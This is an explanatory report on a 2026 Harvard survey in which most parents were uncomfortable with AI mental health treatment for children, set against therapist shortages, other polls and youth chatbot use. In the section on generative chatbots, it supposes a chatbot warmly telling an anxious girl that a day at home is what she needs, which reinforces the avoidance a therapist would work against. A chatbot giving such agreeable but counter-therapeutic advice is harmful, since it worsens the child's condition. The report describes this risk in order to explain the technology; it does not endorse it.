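# The 2026 Harvard survey of parents on mental health chatbots for children

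## Children's mental health care and the chatbots now available

In November 2025, researchers from Harvard Medical School, Boston Children's Hospital and the research institute RAND asked 572 US parents how comfortable they were with the idea of AI-powered mental health treatment for their children. Seventy-six percent answered "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable". Powell (2026) reported the result in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, an article for the Harvard Gazette, the university's news site, and discussed it in the context of a shortage of therapists and young people's existing use of chatbots.

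### Who treats children

For many American children the first stop is a pediatrician or family doctor. These primary care providers can screen for anxiety or depression, prescribe the commoner medicines and refer a child to a specialist. HRSA's *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025) puts their share of mental health office visits at 32 percent for 2012 to 2014, counting patients of all ages. (HRSA is the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that tracks the supply of clinicians. "Behavioral health" is the American umbrella term for mental health and addiction care.)

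Psychologists, who usually hold a doctorate, carry out formal assessments and provide therapy, but in most states they cannot prescribe medication. Child and adolescent psychiatrists are physicians with further training in mental disorders in young people. They can prescribe, and they tend to see the more severe or complicated cases. Counselors and clinical social workers, most of whom have a master's degree, provide much of the routine weekly therapy. School counselors, a separate occupation, see children during the school day, often briefly, and divide their time between emotional problems and matters such as course choices. HRSA counts about 531,000 social workers, 154,000 mental health counselors, 104,000 psychologists with doctorates and 52,000 psychiatrists in the country. Those totals include clinicians for every age group, many of whom never treat children.

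A child treated for anxiety will probably get some form of behavioral therapy, which works on what the child does now and spends little time on where the problem came from. For example, a 12-year-old who is afraid that classmates will laugh at her might begin to miss school. Staying home brings relief, which makes her more likely to do it again, and she gets no evidence against her fear. A therapist would help her list the situations she avoids, rank them by how frightening they are, and enter them one at a time, starting with the milder ones. She might answer one question in class well before giving a talk. Cognitive behavioral therapy, the most widely used form, also addresses her thoughts. She might write down what she expects to happen and later compare it with what did. The therapist also coaches the parents, who may be reinforcing the avoidance by letting her stay home. With younger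 children whose problem is defiance or aggression, coaching the parents can be most of the treatment.

In 2021, 18.9 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 and 11.3 percent of those aged 5 to 11 had received medication, counseling or therapy for their mental health in the previous 12 months, according to a federal household survey (Zablotsky and Ng, 2023, *Mental Health Treatment Among Children Aged 5–17 Years*).

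### How many go without

The largest recent study of children's unmet need for mental health care uses the Household Pulse Survey, a Census Bureau questionnaire. Alyssa Burnett of the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute and colleagues analyzed 2023 and 2024 responses from 173,174 households with children. HealthDay's *20 percent of households have child needing mental health treatment* (2026) reports that 19.6 percent of households had a child who needed treatment, after weighting to match the national population. In 24.8 percent of those households, a child did not get treatment that the parent thought was needed.

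The second figure is a quarter of the households with a need, or about 5 percent of all households with children. HealthDay quotes a statement from Burnett that omits this qualification and, read literally, overstates the problem about fivefold. The figure also counts households, not children. Homes with several children reported unmet need more often than homes with one (27.8 against 21.0 percent), as one would expect even if every child had the same chance of treatment, since a household is counted if even one child goes untreated.

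Only 21.8 percent of the households with unmet need gave difficulty getting treatment as a reason, which complicates using the 24.8 percent figure as a measure of the therapist shortage. Some parents may have been waiting to see whether the trouble passed, and some children may have refused to go. HRSA also lists stigma and cost among the barriers to care. Among households whose children did get treatment, 16.6 percent reported difficulty getting it. The study relies on parents' reports at a single point in time, and Contemporary Pediatrics' *Alyssa Burnett, MPH, PMP, highlights treatment gap in child mental health* (2026) relays Burnett's caution that such data cannot establish causes.

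Other measures are higher, mostly because they measure different things. HRSA reports that 61 percent of adolescents who had a major depressive episode received treatment in 2024, which leaves 39 percent untreated. That number comes from a federal survey that interviews adolescents and applies diagnostic criteria to their answers, so it can include depressed teenagers whose parents have noticed nothing, which the Pulse figure cannot. *Percent of Children (Ages 3-17) Who Faced Difficulties Obtaining Mental Health Care*, from the health policy organization KFF, gives 53 percent for 2024, counting everything from "somewhat" difficult to impossible. This is presumably a percentage of children who needed care, since far fewer than half of all children seek any. The 53 percent would include a family that found a therapist after a few weeks of phone calls, even though that family would not count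 as having unmet need.

### How long the others wait

The waiting time in the Gazette's article comes from Massachusetts. The Association for Behavioral Healthcare (ABH), a trade group for the state's treatment providers, found that young patients waited an average of four months for a first assessment, therapy or management of psychiatric prescriptions. *Children face longer wait times for behavioral healthcare in Mass., report finds* (Ferland, 2026), a local newspaper article that appears to cover the same report, gave nearly five months for assessments. It quoted the association's president, Lydia Conley, as saying that children's waits had "significantly increased".

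This figure is for Massachusetts only, and it may not describe the whole state. In an earlier survey, ABH (2022) questioned its members that run mental health clinics. If the new survey worked the same way, it leaves out therapists in private practice, whose waits could be shorter for families able to pay them. The association also has an interest in showing that its members are short of money and staff, though the staffing trouble looks real. In the earlier survey, 13 clinicians left the clinics for every 10 who joined. State officials do not have much better numbers. A commission whose report the Massachusetts Legislature has published concluded that the state needs better data on waiting times and unmet need.

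HRSA cites a national average wait of 48 days for behavioral health services. That average is not specific to children, so the gap between 48 days and four months cannot show that Massachusetts is worse than elsewhere. Psychiatric News' *Survey Reveals Stark Difficulty in Obtaining Appointments for Child Psychiatric Care* describes a closer comparison, a test in which callers tried to book first visits with child psychiatrists in three cities. They got an appointment with 11 percent of the psychiatrists on their list. Nineteen percent of the telephone numbers were wrong, and a quarter of the psychiatrists were taking no new patients. Where there was an opening, the average wait was 44 days in person and 37 days by video. Average waits leave out people who never get an appointment, and most attempts in this test failed. Callers who offered to pay cash or named a private insurer were about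 three times as likely to succeed as those who said they had Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

### How many clinicians are missing

The federal government designates areas that are short of mental health professionals, and by HRSA's count 137 million people, about 40 percent of the population, lived in one in December 2025. According to the Institute of Medicine of Chicago (IOMC), an area generally qualifies when it has at least 30,000 residents per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that 27.3 percent of the need in these areas is met and that removing every designation would require 6,800 more practitioners. These figures cover patients of all ages. Because the usual test is the ratio of residents to psychiatrists, a town with plenty of counselors can still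 be designated as having a shortage.

The American Hospital Association's *Better health for children and adolescents* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of US counties have no child and adolescent psychiatrist. Many of those counties are thinly populated, so less than 70 percent of children live in them. Psychologists and counselors are spread more evenly, but rural counties are more likely than urban ones to have none. In 2021, according to HRSA, 45 percent of rural counties had no psychologist, compared with 16 percent of urban counties, and 18 percent had no counselor, compared with 5 percent of urban counties.

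HRSA also projects supply and demand to 2038. The table shows the expected surplus or shortfall in full-time posts for four professions that treat children, with the share of demand that supply would cover in brackets. The column for psychologists includes those who see only adults.

| Scenario | Child psychiatrists | Psychologists | School counselors | Social workers for children, families and schools |
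|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present patterns continue | −7,030 (61%) | −99,840 (48%) | −39,680 (80%) | +5,860 (103%) |
| Demand rises | −8,840 (55%) | −119,300 (43%) | −60,330 (73%) | −11,910 (94%) |
| Demand rises and access improves | −19,770 (36%) | −152,520 (37%) | no projection | −28,480 (86%) |

These projections come from a simulation, and the range in each column shows how much they depend on its assumptions. If more families seek care and face fewer obstacles, the shortage of child psychiatrists nearly triples, and a small surplus of child and family social workers becomes a deficit. HRSA warns that the projections and the shortage areas are based on different concepts, so today's shortage of 6,800 practitioners is not comparable to the projected shortage of 7,030 child psychiatrists in 2038.

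Telehealth, or care by video or telephone, has made distance less of an obstacle. For *Availability of Telehealth Services for Children at Mental Health Treatment Facilities*, Cantor, McBain and colleagues (2026) had researchers pose as customers and contact outpatient facilities across the country between September 2024 and May 2025. Of the 5,559 facilities that responded, 77.6 percent treated children, and 77.5 percent of those offered children telehealth. This lets a rural child see a distant therapist, but it doesn't give therapists more time to see patients.

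### What counts as a mental health chatbot

A mental health chatbot is any program that converses with a person about emotional or psychological problems, whether or not it was built for that. One way to sort these chatbots is by their intended purpose. A purpose-built therapy chatbot delivers psychological treatment. The best-known example is Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers developed and have tested on adults in a clinical trial. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT handles homework, recipes and computer code, but people also talk to it about their troubles. Hao Yu, a Harvard researcher who surveys young people's use of AI, said in an interview, *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), that such models "are not designed to provide mental health advice". A companion chatbot is meant to form an emotional bond with its user. Companion chatbots are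 not sold as treatment, but a lonely child may well confide in one. On Character.AI people talk with invented personalities, while Replika gives each user a single persistent friend or partner.

The other way to sort chatbots is by how they produce a reply. A rule-based chatbot follows a branching script. Woebot, a therapy app that its maker withdrew in 2025, largely worked this way. A retrieval-based chatbot also has prepared replies, but it uses a statistical model to choose the one that best fits the message. Wysa, another therapy app, originally worked roughly like this. A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose a new reply to each message. ChatGPT, Therabot and today's companion chatbots are generative. Chatbots with the same purpose can therefore produce replies in very different ways, as Woebot and Therabot did.

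To see the difference, suppose the 12-year-old from earlier types that her stomach hurts every morning, that she doesn't want to go to school and that everyone is going to laugh at her.

A rule-based program searches a message for words and phrases that its developers listed in advance. Suppose a girl writes that her stomach hurts, that she doesn't want to go to school, and that she is afraid of being laughed at. If "don't want to go to school" is on the list, the program displays what a clinician wrote about school worries, perhaps a line about how common they are and three buttons: a test, other kids, something else. If she taps "other kids", the next stored screen offers a breathing exercise. Her fear of being laughed at doesn't affect the response, because no rule mentions laughing. If the developers had given "stomach hurts" a higher priority, she would have received advice about feeling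 ill. If nothing in her message had matched, she would have seen a stock request to rephrase it. The advantage is that a clinician can read every sentence the program can produce before any child sees it. A retrieval-based program would handle unexpected wording better, because it compares meanings as well as words, but its answers would still be prewritten.

A generative program feeds the developer's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the new message to a language model. The model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The reply might connect the stomach aches with the fear of being laughed at, explain that worry can cause real pain, and ask what happened the last time she went in. It might also suggest one small step for tomorrow, much as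 a behavioral therapist would. Or it might tell her, just as warmly, that a day at home sounds like what she needs, which is the avoidance a therapist would be trying to undo. The same message can produce either reply on different occasions. The developer can make the better reply more likely through training and instructions, but no clinician can read all the possible replies beforehand.

Some products combine the methods. A generative model writes the ordinary replies, but when a message mentions suicide, a fixed rule takes over and displays a crisis line number.

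## What the survey found about parents' comfort

Powell reports that 76 percent of the 572 parents surveyed were uncomfortable, while about 24 percent chose "somewhat comfortable" or "very comfortable". All of them had at least one child between 5 and 17. The survey's first author is Rosemary Martoma, an instructor in pediatrics at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital. It appeared in JAMA Pediatrics in November 2026, a year after the fieldwork.

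The survey is easy to confuse with RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), because RAND researchers worked on both and the fieldwork for both took place in the same month. The RAND study surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about their own use of chatbots.

Powell does not give the full wording of the questions or explain how the researchers recruited the parents. Powell reports which parents were more comfortable, but not by how much. Simple arithmetic can partly fill a few of these gaps.

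### How precise the 76 percent is

Suppose the researchers had drawn 572 names at random from a list of every American parent with a school-age child. A second draw would have produced different names and a slightly different percentage. The margin of error describes how widely such draws scatter. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.76 and n = 572, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. About 95 in 100 random samples of this size would give a result within 3.5 points of the true figure.

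Real surveys are less precise than this. Some groups respond more readily than others, so pollsters give extra weight to underrepresented groups. If fathers made up a quarter of a sample but half of the population, each father's answer would count double. The result then depends more heavily on fewer people, so it varies more by chance. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the weights and the average weight is one.

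YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), which reports results from the polling company's April survey of 1,082 adults, gives s as 0.848. The multiplier is therefore 1.72, so the survey is about as precise as a purely random sample of 629 people. The margin of error grows from 3.0 points to 3.9, the figure YouGov reports. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of 3.3 points for 1,458 parents of teenagers, compared with 2.6 for a purely random sample of that size.

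If the Harvard team weighted its answers about as unevenly, the margin of error on the 76 percent figure is roughly 4.5 points. The true share is then probably between 71 and 81 percent, a large majority at either end of the range.

The margin of error does not account for bias in who took part. Parents who distrust AI may have been more likely to respond, or parents who are at ease online may have been easier to reach. But such a bias would have to be extreme to produce the majority who said they were uncomfortable. If only half of all parents were uncomfortable, they would have had to be about three times as likely as other parents to take part to make up 76 percent of the sample.

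Findings about smaller groups are much less precise. Twenty-four percent of the 572 parents is about 137 people, so any percentage describing them, such as the share who are fathers, has a margin of error of up to 8 points before weighting and perhaps 11 after.

### Two answers in one figure

The Gazette's subtitle describes the 76 percent as "less than comfortable", which doesn't distinguish parents who were "not too comfortable" from those who were "not comfortable at all". The two groups may differ in how open they are to changing their minds. A father who is not too comfortable might agree to let his daughter use a chatbot if her pediatrician recommended a particular program and offered to monitor it, while one who is not comfortable at all has probably ruled it out.

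When YouGov asked adults how they would feel about working with an AI therapist themselves, 49 percent said "very uncomfortable" and 17 percent "somewhat uncomfortable", so about three-quarters of those who were uncomfortable chose the stronger answer. The 76 percent of parents in the Harvard survey may divide similarly, but the two scales differ. YouGov's runs from comfort to discomfort and includes a "don't know" option, while Harvard's four answers range from no comfort to a lot. A parent with no strong feelings has no obvious place on the Harvard scale and may choose "not too comfortable" as the closest fit. The Harvard percentages add up to 100, so the researchers either offered no "not sure" answer or left such answers out.

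It is also unclear what parents imagined when they answered. The article uses "AI-powered treatment", "AI-led therapy" and "chatbots" more or less interchangeably, though they mean different things. AI-powered treatment could be a therapy chatbot supervised by a psychologist, an app that picks the next exercise from a menu, or software that helps a human therapist plan sessions. The word "chatbot" probably makes most parents think of ChatGPT, but a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend is not getting treatment in any ordinary sense. A parent could accept that use and still refuse to let a program treat the same child for depression, or could accept only a supervised program.

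People rate formats differently when a survey asks about each one separately. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* surveyed 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the US public about an AI chatbot, an AI avatar and video sessions with a human therapist. Overall acceptance of the two AI tools was neutral to slightly negative, while all three groups viewed the video sessions more favorably.

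Polls that ask similar questions about using AI for emotional problems can get very different results. In April 2026, 6 percent of adults told YouGov that they had used AI "for therapy". *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support*, which reports a September 2025 survey by the polling company Verasight, puts the share who had used it for "mental-health or emotional-support purposes" at 22 percent. The word "therapy" doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in August 2025 YouGov also asked about AI-powered tools for mental health or emotional well-being, which sounds much closer to Verasight's question, and only 4 percent said they had used them. Perhaps "AI-powered tools" made people think of special products. The two companies also recruit their respondents differently. A gap of several points between two polls on this subject is therefore weak evidence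 that the people in them think differently.

### What parents cared about

Parents' main concerns about AI treatment were accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a medical professional's recommendation, and confidentiality and privacy. They were less concerned about cost, flexible scheduling and the wait for an appointment. Martoma told Powell that parents were "really prioritizing diagnostic accuracy".

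The order of the list is informative, but the article gives no percentages. If 90 percent of parents had called accuracy very important and 80 percent had said the same of cost, cost would have ranked lower despite mattering to most parents. The list also mixes reasons to refuse a chatbot, such as the fear that it will misread a child, with possible conditions for accepting one, such as a doctor's recommendation. The reported results do not show how many of the 76 percent would become comfortable if a program met every condition on the list.

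It is a little odd that diagnosis came first in a survey about treatment, because a program could leave diagnosis to a clinician and only deliver the exercises that follow. Parents may not separate the two, and they are hard to separate in practice, since anyone who treats a child has to keep judging whether the original diagnosis was right. Martoma thinks it makes sense for parents to be most tentative about accuracy.

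Most of the parents who answered were probably not looking for a therapist, so the low ranking of cost and waiting time doesn't show that parents don't mind the therapist shortage. If the Harvard sample resembled the households in the Census Bureau data, about 112 of the 572 parents had a child who needed treatment, and only about 28 had a child who was going without it. Parents who have spent four months on a waiting list might be less willing to put accuracy ahead of speed than parents whose children are well, but 28 such parents are too few to change the overall order or to analyze separately with any precision.

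Adults have some of the same concerns about AI tools for their own mental health. YouGov surveyed 1,502 adults in August 2025 and found that 49 percent worried about privacy or data security and 42 percent about a lack of empathy or emotional intelligence. Only 8 percent saw no major risks.

### Which parents were more comfortable

Parents who were at least somewhat comfortable with AI treatment for their children tended to be comfortable with AI-led therapy for themselves, and they expected AI to do about as well as human professionals or better. Parents were also more comfortable if one of their children had received behavioral therapy in the past year. Everyday use of chatbots, whether by the parent or the child, made no detectable difference.

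The link between comfort and expectations is unsurprising, but it doesn't show which came first. Some parents may be comfortable because they think AI is good at therapy, while others may rate it highly because they simply like the technology. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* similarly found that people's acceptance of AI tools was more closely related to their general attitudes to AI than to their professional role or demographic background.

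Parents in families with experience of therapy were more comfortable with chatbots, which is surprising because parents who have watched a good therapist at work might be harder to satisfy. Perhaps they have learned that much of behavioral therapy consists of structured exercises, which look easier to automate than a heart-to-heart talk. They may also have found out how hard it is to get an appointment. In the adult study, by contrast, the general public was more optimistic about AI chatbots and avatars than either patients or clinicians.

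The article does not give the size of this association, but a rough lower limit can be estimated from the sample size. Based on federal treatment figures for 2021, about 65 to 108 of the 572 parents would have had a child in some form of mental health treatment during the past year. If 90 parents did and 482 did not, an ordinary statistical test would detect a difference in comfort only if it was at least about 10 points. So if the researchers made a simple comparison of this kind, probably about a third or more of the parents of treated children were comfortable, compared with about 22 percent of the other parents. Differences detected in small samples also tend to be overestimates, so the true gap could be smaller.

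The same arithmetic weakens the finding that everyday chatbot use was not linked to comfort. Even if parents were split evenly between users and non-users, which would make the comparison most precise, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 points before weighting and 9 after. If 28 percent of users and 20 percent of non-users had been comfortable, the researchers could not have distinguished that gap from chance. The measure of children's use is probably inaccurate as well if it came from parents, since 28 percent of parents of teenagers told Pew Research Center they were not sure whether their teen used chatbots. The safest reading is that familiarity with chatbots does not make a dramatic difference to parents' comfort, though it may make a modest one.

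### Comfort, permission and belief

Comfort is a feeling about an idea, and parents often act against such feelings. A mother may be uncomfortable with the thought of a general anesthetic for her son and still consent to a particular procedure once someone has explained the risks and alternatives. The Harvard question, as reported, did not include a specific child or treatment, or any explanation of risks and alternatives. A parent who is comfortable with AI therapy may also never look for any.

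YouGov's April 2026 poll asked the same adults whether they were comfortable with an AI therapist and whether they had used AI for therapy or would consider it. Overall, the share was 23 percent for both, but the two shares differed within age groups. Among people aged 30 to 44, 28 percent were comfortable, while 35 percent had used AI for therapy or would consider it. Among those 65 and older, 21 percent were comfortable and 14 percent had used it or would consider it. Each group has fewer than 300 people, so the sizes of these gaps are rough. Still, at least some people aged 30 to 44 seem ready to consider AI therapy even though it makes them uneasy.

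Answers also change when people are asked whom they would consult first, since someone who is comfortable with chatbots might still turn to a person before using one. Verasight's *Turning to AI when distressed remains unlikely* reports that 75 percent of adults thought it unlikely that they would consult an AI assistant before a human if they felt significantly distressed that night, while 18 percent thought it likely.

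People's views of a practice in general can also differ from what they would accept in their own case, as a hospital survey of 71 parents illustrates. In *Parents' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, 60.6 percent did not support the use of AI in hospitals, yet 73.2 percent would accept AI robots for interventions on children there, so at least a third of the parents gave both answers. Their answers about trust also conflicted, with 70 percent thinking that robots could increase their confidence and 62 percent thinking that robots would reduce it. The survey is very small and concerns hospital robots rather than chatbots, but people often answer inconsistently when asked about things they have never seen. *Digital Support for Family Caregivers*, a study of attitudes to an imaginary AI companion, treats its answers as anticipated attitudes and not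 as evidence of use, and the Harvard result should be treated the same way.

In June 2026 a Pew survey of 3,488 adults asked a different question: whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 36 percent said chatbots do more to hurt people with depression, and 17 percent said they do more to help. A third were not sure, and 14 percent said neither. Opinion was more evenly divided on stress, with 29 percent choosing hurt and 22 percent choosing help. For loneliness, 39 percent chose hurt and 19 percent chose help.

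Only about a third of adults think that chatbots make things worse for people with depression, while two-thirds would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist. The polls used different samples, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people are uncomfortable without being convinced of any harm. Some may not know whether chatbots are harmful, and others may prefer to talk to a person. Parents could easily be the same, in which case the 76 percent figure would not show that they think AI treatment is dangerous.

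### How other polls compare

The closest comparison to the Harvard survey is another Pew survey, conducted a few weeks earlier. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what 1,458 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds thought about different uses of chatbots. The questionnaire named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples, so these parents had general-purpose and companion chatbots in mind. Pew asked whether they would be "okay with" their teen using one to "get emotional support or advice". This wording is closer to permission than to comfort, and it does not mention treatment.

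| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, November 2025 | 572 parents of children aged 5–17 | Comfort with AI-powered treatment for their children | 24% | 76% | none reported |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 parents of teens aged 13–17 | Okay with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 18% | 58% | 20% |
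| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 adults | Comfort with an AI therapist for themselves | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for depression | 17% | 36% | 33% |

Among parents in the Pew survey who gave a definite answer, 24 percent were okay with the idea and 76 percent were not, the same split as in the Harvard survey. Pew's overall figures were lower, at 18 percent and 58 percent, because they included parents who were unsure or had never heard of chatbots. The exact match is luck, since the questions and the children's ages differed, but it does suggest that the Harvard sample was not unusual. It also suggests that some of the Harvard parents who objected would have said "not sure" if they had been able to.

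In the Pew survey, 79 percent of parents were okay with their teen using a chatbot to search for information, 69 percent for fun and 58 percent for help with schoolwork. Support fell to 28 percent for casual conversation and 18 percent for emotional support, the only use that a majority rejected. Parents apparently object to the personal nature of the exchange, which fits the Harvard finding that everyday use made no detectable difference to comfort.

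Comfort also varied by income. About three in ten parents in lower-income households would be okay with a chatbot for emotional support, a higher share than in middle- and upper-income households. Richer parents were more accepting of chatbots for information and entertainment. McClain and colleagues also found that Black parents were more comfortable with chatbots for emotional support than Hispanic or White parents. Poorer families may be more open to emotional support from chatbots because they have fewer alternatives, since callers with Medicaid had trouble booking a child psychiatrist, but the survey did not test that explanation. When YouGov asked adults about AI therapy for themselves, 22 percent of those with family incomes under $50,000 were comfortable with it, compared with 30 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. That difference could be due to chance, but the results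 don't support the idea that people with less money are generally keener on AI therapy.

None of these questions offered a choice between a chatbot and no help. YouGov's question came closest to naming an alternative, since it specified an AI therapist on a smartphone app "rather than having an in-person visit". Many people who would turn down a chatbot when a therapist is available might accept one if they faced a long wait, but a poll that doesn't mention the wait can't show how many.

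### For their children and for themselves

The polls are only weak evidence that parents are more cautious for a child than for themselves. Among adults who gave YouGov a definite answer, 26 percent were comfortable with an AI therapist for themselves, practically the same as the 24 percent of parents who were comfortable with AI treatment for their children.

Adults in general are not the ideal comparison, because many are too old or too young to have children at school. Parents of school-age children fall into both the 30-to-44 and 45-to-64 age groups, and comparing parents with each group gives opposite results. Among 30- to 44-year-olds with a definite answer, 33 percent were comfortable with mental health chatbots for themselves, which would suggest that parents are noticeably more cautious for their children. Among 45- to 64-year-olds, only 15 percent were comfortable, which would suggest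 that parents are less cautious for their children.

Parents are also more open to AI than other adults of any age. In the same poll, YouGov found that 39 percent of parents with children under 18 had used AI for personal advice, compared with 25 percent of all adults. Half of the parents had used it for health advice. Yet only 30 percent thought parents should let their children use AI tools of any kind, while 42 percent thought it was a bad idea. This is better evidence of a double standard, since the same parents answered all the questions. But it compares what parents have done with what they recommend to others, and the averages suggest that the poll included only about 200 parents. Fathers were more favorable than mothers to children's use of AI tools, by 37 percent to 24 percent. A survey that included too many mothers and didn't correct for it would therefore probably make parents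 look more cautious than they are.

The Harvard researchers are best placed to determine whether parents' discomfort is specific to children, because they asked the same parents about AI therapy for themselves. Powell reports that parents who were comfortable with one tended to be comfortable with the other, but not how many were comfortable using it themselves. A figure close to 24 percent would mean that the discomfort has little to do with childhood, while 40 percent would mean that a good part of it is specifically about children. The other polls somewhat favor the first possibility. Most adults do not want an AI therapist, and parents seem to feel much the same about one for their children, with perhaps some extra caution.

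### Whether opinion is moving

The Harvard answers were a year old when they were published, and opinions about AI can change quickly. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an August 2025 result for almost the same question about an AI therapist, with 21 percent of adults comfortable and 68 percent uncomfortable, compared with 23 and 66 percent in April 2026. These two-point changes are well within the margin of error.

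Comfort among adults under 30 rose from 23 to 37 percent in those eight months. Each poll included fewer than 300 people of that age, so the margin on the change is about 10 points, and the real increase could be anywhere between 4 and 24 points. Comfort also rose among people 65 and older, from 13 to 21 percent. Since the overall figure hardly moved, comfort among people between 30 and 64, the age range of most parents of school-age children, cannot have risen much and may even have fallen. There is no sign here that the Harvard figure was out of date by the spring of 2026, although the youngest parents may be becoming more comfortable. Adults now in their twenties will make up many of the parents in a similar survey in ten years.

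Young adults also became more worried during roughly the same period. In June 2025, 29 percent of those under 30 told YouGov they were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse. By spring 2026, the share was 45 percent. Among adults of all ages, it rose from 35 to 43 percent.

These two trends are compatible. The 37 percent who were comfortable and the 45 percent who were very concerned could be entirely different people, since they add up to less than 100 percent. As young people gain experience with chatbots, some may come to like them and others to distrust them, leaving fewer undecided. Or the same person may feel able to use a chatbot sensibly but worry about more vulnerable people. Pew found a similar pattern when it surveyed adults in June 2026. Those under 30 were more likely than the oldest adults to say that chatbots help people with depression (23 versus 8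 percent) and also that chatbots hurt them (41 versus 32 percent). Kikuchi and colleagues report that 46 percent of people 65 and older were not sure, compared with 20 percent of those under 30.

### What parents said in a London workshop

A poll with fixed answers gives parents little room to explain themselves. In a project that Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Technology matters*, researchers at King's College London instead read two stories to six parents and, in separate workshops, to 12 young people aged 13 to 18. The researchers were developing software to analyze recordings in which a parent talks freely about a child for five minutes. Clinicians can rate the warmth and negativity in such a recording to help predict the child's later mental health, but this takes too much time for routine use. The team worked with a science fiction writer on the stories, which imagine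 where the software might lead. In one, a mother goes through the assessment to get support for her daughter. In the other, a young mother has to disclose her childhood risk score when she applies for a job.

The parents, who included autistic and non-autistic parents of autistic children, doubted that software could follow the nuances of human speech. They feared it would be biased against neurodivergent parents, who may express themselves differently. They also objected that families might have to hand over personal data to get services, and one parent pointed out that future technology might identify families from anonymous recordings. Another thought AI should "never be more than a helper for grunt work". But the parents also suggested uses for AI, such as speeding up the early stages of an assessment or pulling together diagnostic information for clinicians and families. They did not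 treat human judgment as a gold standard, because different clinicians had told them very different things about their children.

Six parents are too few to represent parents in general, and a story about a job applicant with a risk score is likely to prompt worries about data. The software assesses families and does not talk to children, so the parents were not judging a mental health chatbot. Even so, their concerns about accuracy, human understanding and privacy resemble those near the top of the Harvard list, and the parents raised them without being given a list.

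Appointment waits were low among the Harvard parents' concerns, but the London parents spoke of waiting lists that last for years and of families who might exaggerate a child's problems to get treatment sooner. Above all, the London parents wanted timely access to clinicians and to treatments that work, which they thought a more efficient assessment tool would not give them. Many of the young people preferred a human doctor to the software, but many also agreed that having the software would be better than nothing.

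## What young people already do, and what their parents know

The Harvard researchers asked parents about treatment, which a parent usually arranges by choosing a provider, giving consent and often paying. A 15-year-old can type a worry into ChatGPT without any of these steps, and her parents may never hear about it. Most current use is of this private kind. *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (MindSite News, 2026) reports that 69 percent of the young people who sought support from AI in a survey by the company Surgo Health went to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude.

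Much of this use is also fairly ordinary. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so worried about a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" Several surveys of mental health use would count this, though few people would call it treatment.

### The RAND survey

The most detailed American figures come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 through RAND's American Life Panel, which recruits its adult members from random samples of postal addresses, and 1,009 responded. The questionnaire listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and others as examples of chatbots. The researchers asked respondents who had used one whether they had ever sought its advice about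 their mental health when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Those who said yes made up 19.2 percent of the whole sample, which corresponds to about 8.2 million young people.

The 19.2 percent figure includes young people who have sought such advice from a chatbot only once. Among users, 42.8 percent sought it at least monthly, including 10.8 percent who did so weekly and 5.8 percent daily or almost daily. The rest hardly ever did. Those who sought advice at least monthly therefore make up about 8 percent of all young people, and those who did so daily or almost daily about 1 percent. RAND points out that 19.2 percent is close to the 19.8 percent who receive counseling from a professional, but asking a chatbot once about exam nerves is not comparable to a course of counseling.

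The sample also includes adults aged 18 to 21, who make up 40.4 percent of it after weighting. Of these adults, 24.1 percent had used a chatbot for advice. Since the overall figure was 19.2 percent, the share among 12- to 17-year-olds must have been about 16 percent. The unweighted counts suggest roughly 10 percent at ages 12 to 14 and 18 percent at 15 to 17. The survey has no data on children under 12, although the Harvard question covered children from the age of five.

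### How fast use is growing

An earlier RAND survey found a share of 13.1 percent (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). The rise to 19.2 percent is an increase of 47 percent. Powell put the increase at 60 percent in his interview with Hao Yu, probably because he worked from rounded figures, since one in five is 60 percent more than one in eight. He also gave the number of participants as 1,727, which is the number invited.

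RAND describes the rise as taking a year, but the team collected the earlier answers in February and March 2025, about nine months before the later ones. With samples of about a thousand each, and some allowance for weighting, the 6-percentage-point increase has a margin of error of about 4 points. Use almost certainly rose, but the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

Regular use doesn't appear to have risen. In the earlier survey, 65.5 percent of users sought advice at least monthly, or 8.6 percent of all young people. In the later survey, the share of all young people was 8.2 percent. The growth came entirely from people who seek advice from chatbots less than once a month.

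Changes in the survey may account for part of the difference. The later question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and stress is common enough to include many people who would not have called themselves sad or angry. The later sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 20 percent of it, compared with 30 percent of the earlier sample. If the age mix had stayed the same, the later result would have been about 18 percent.

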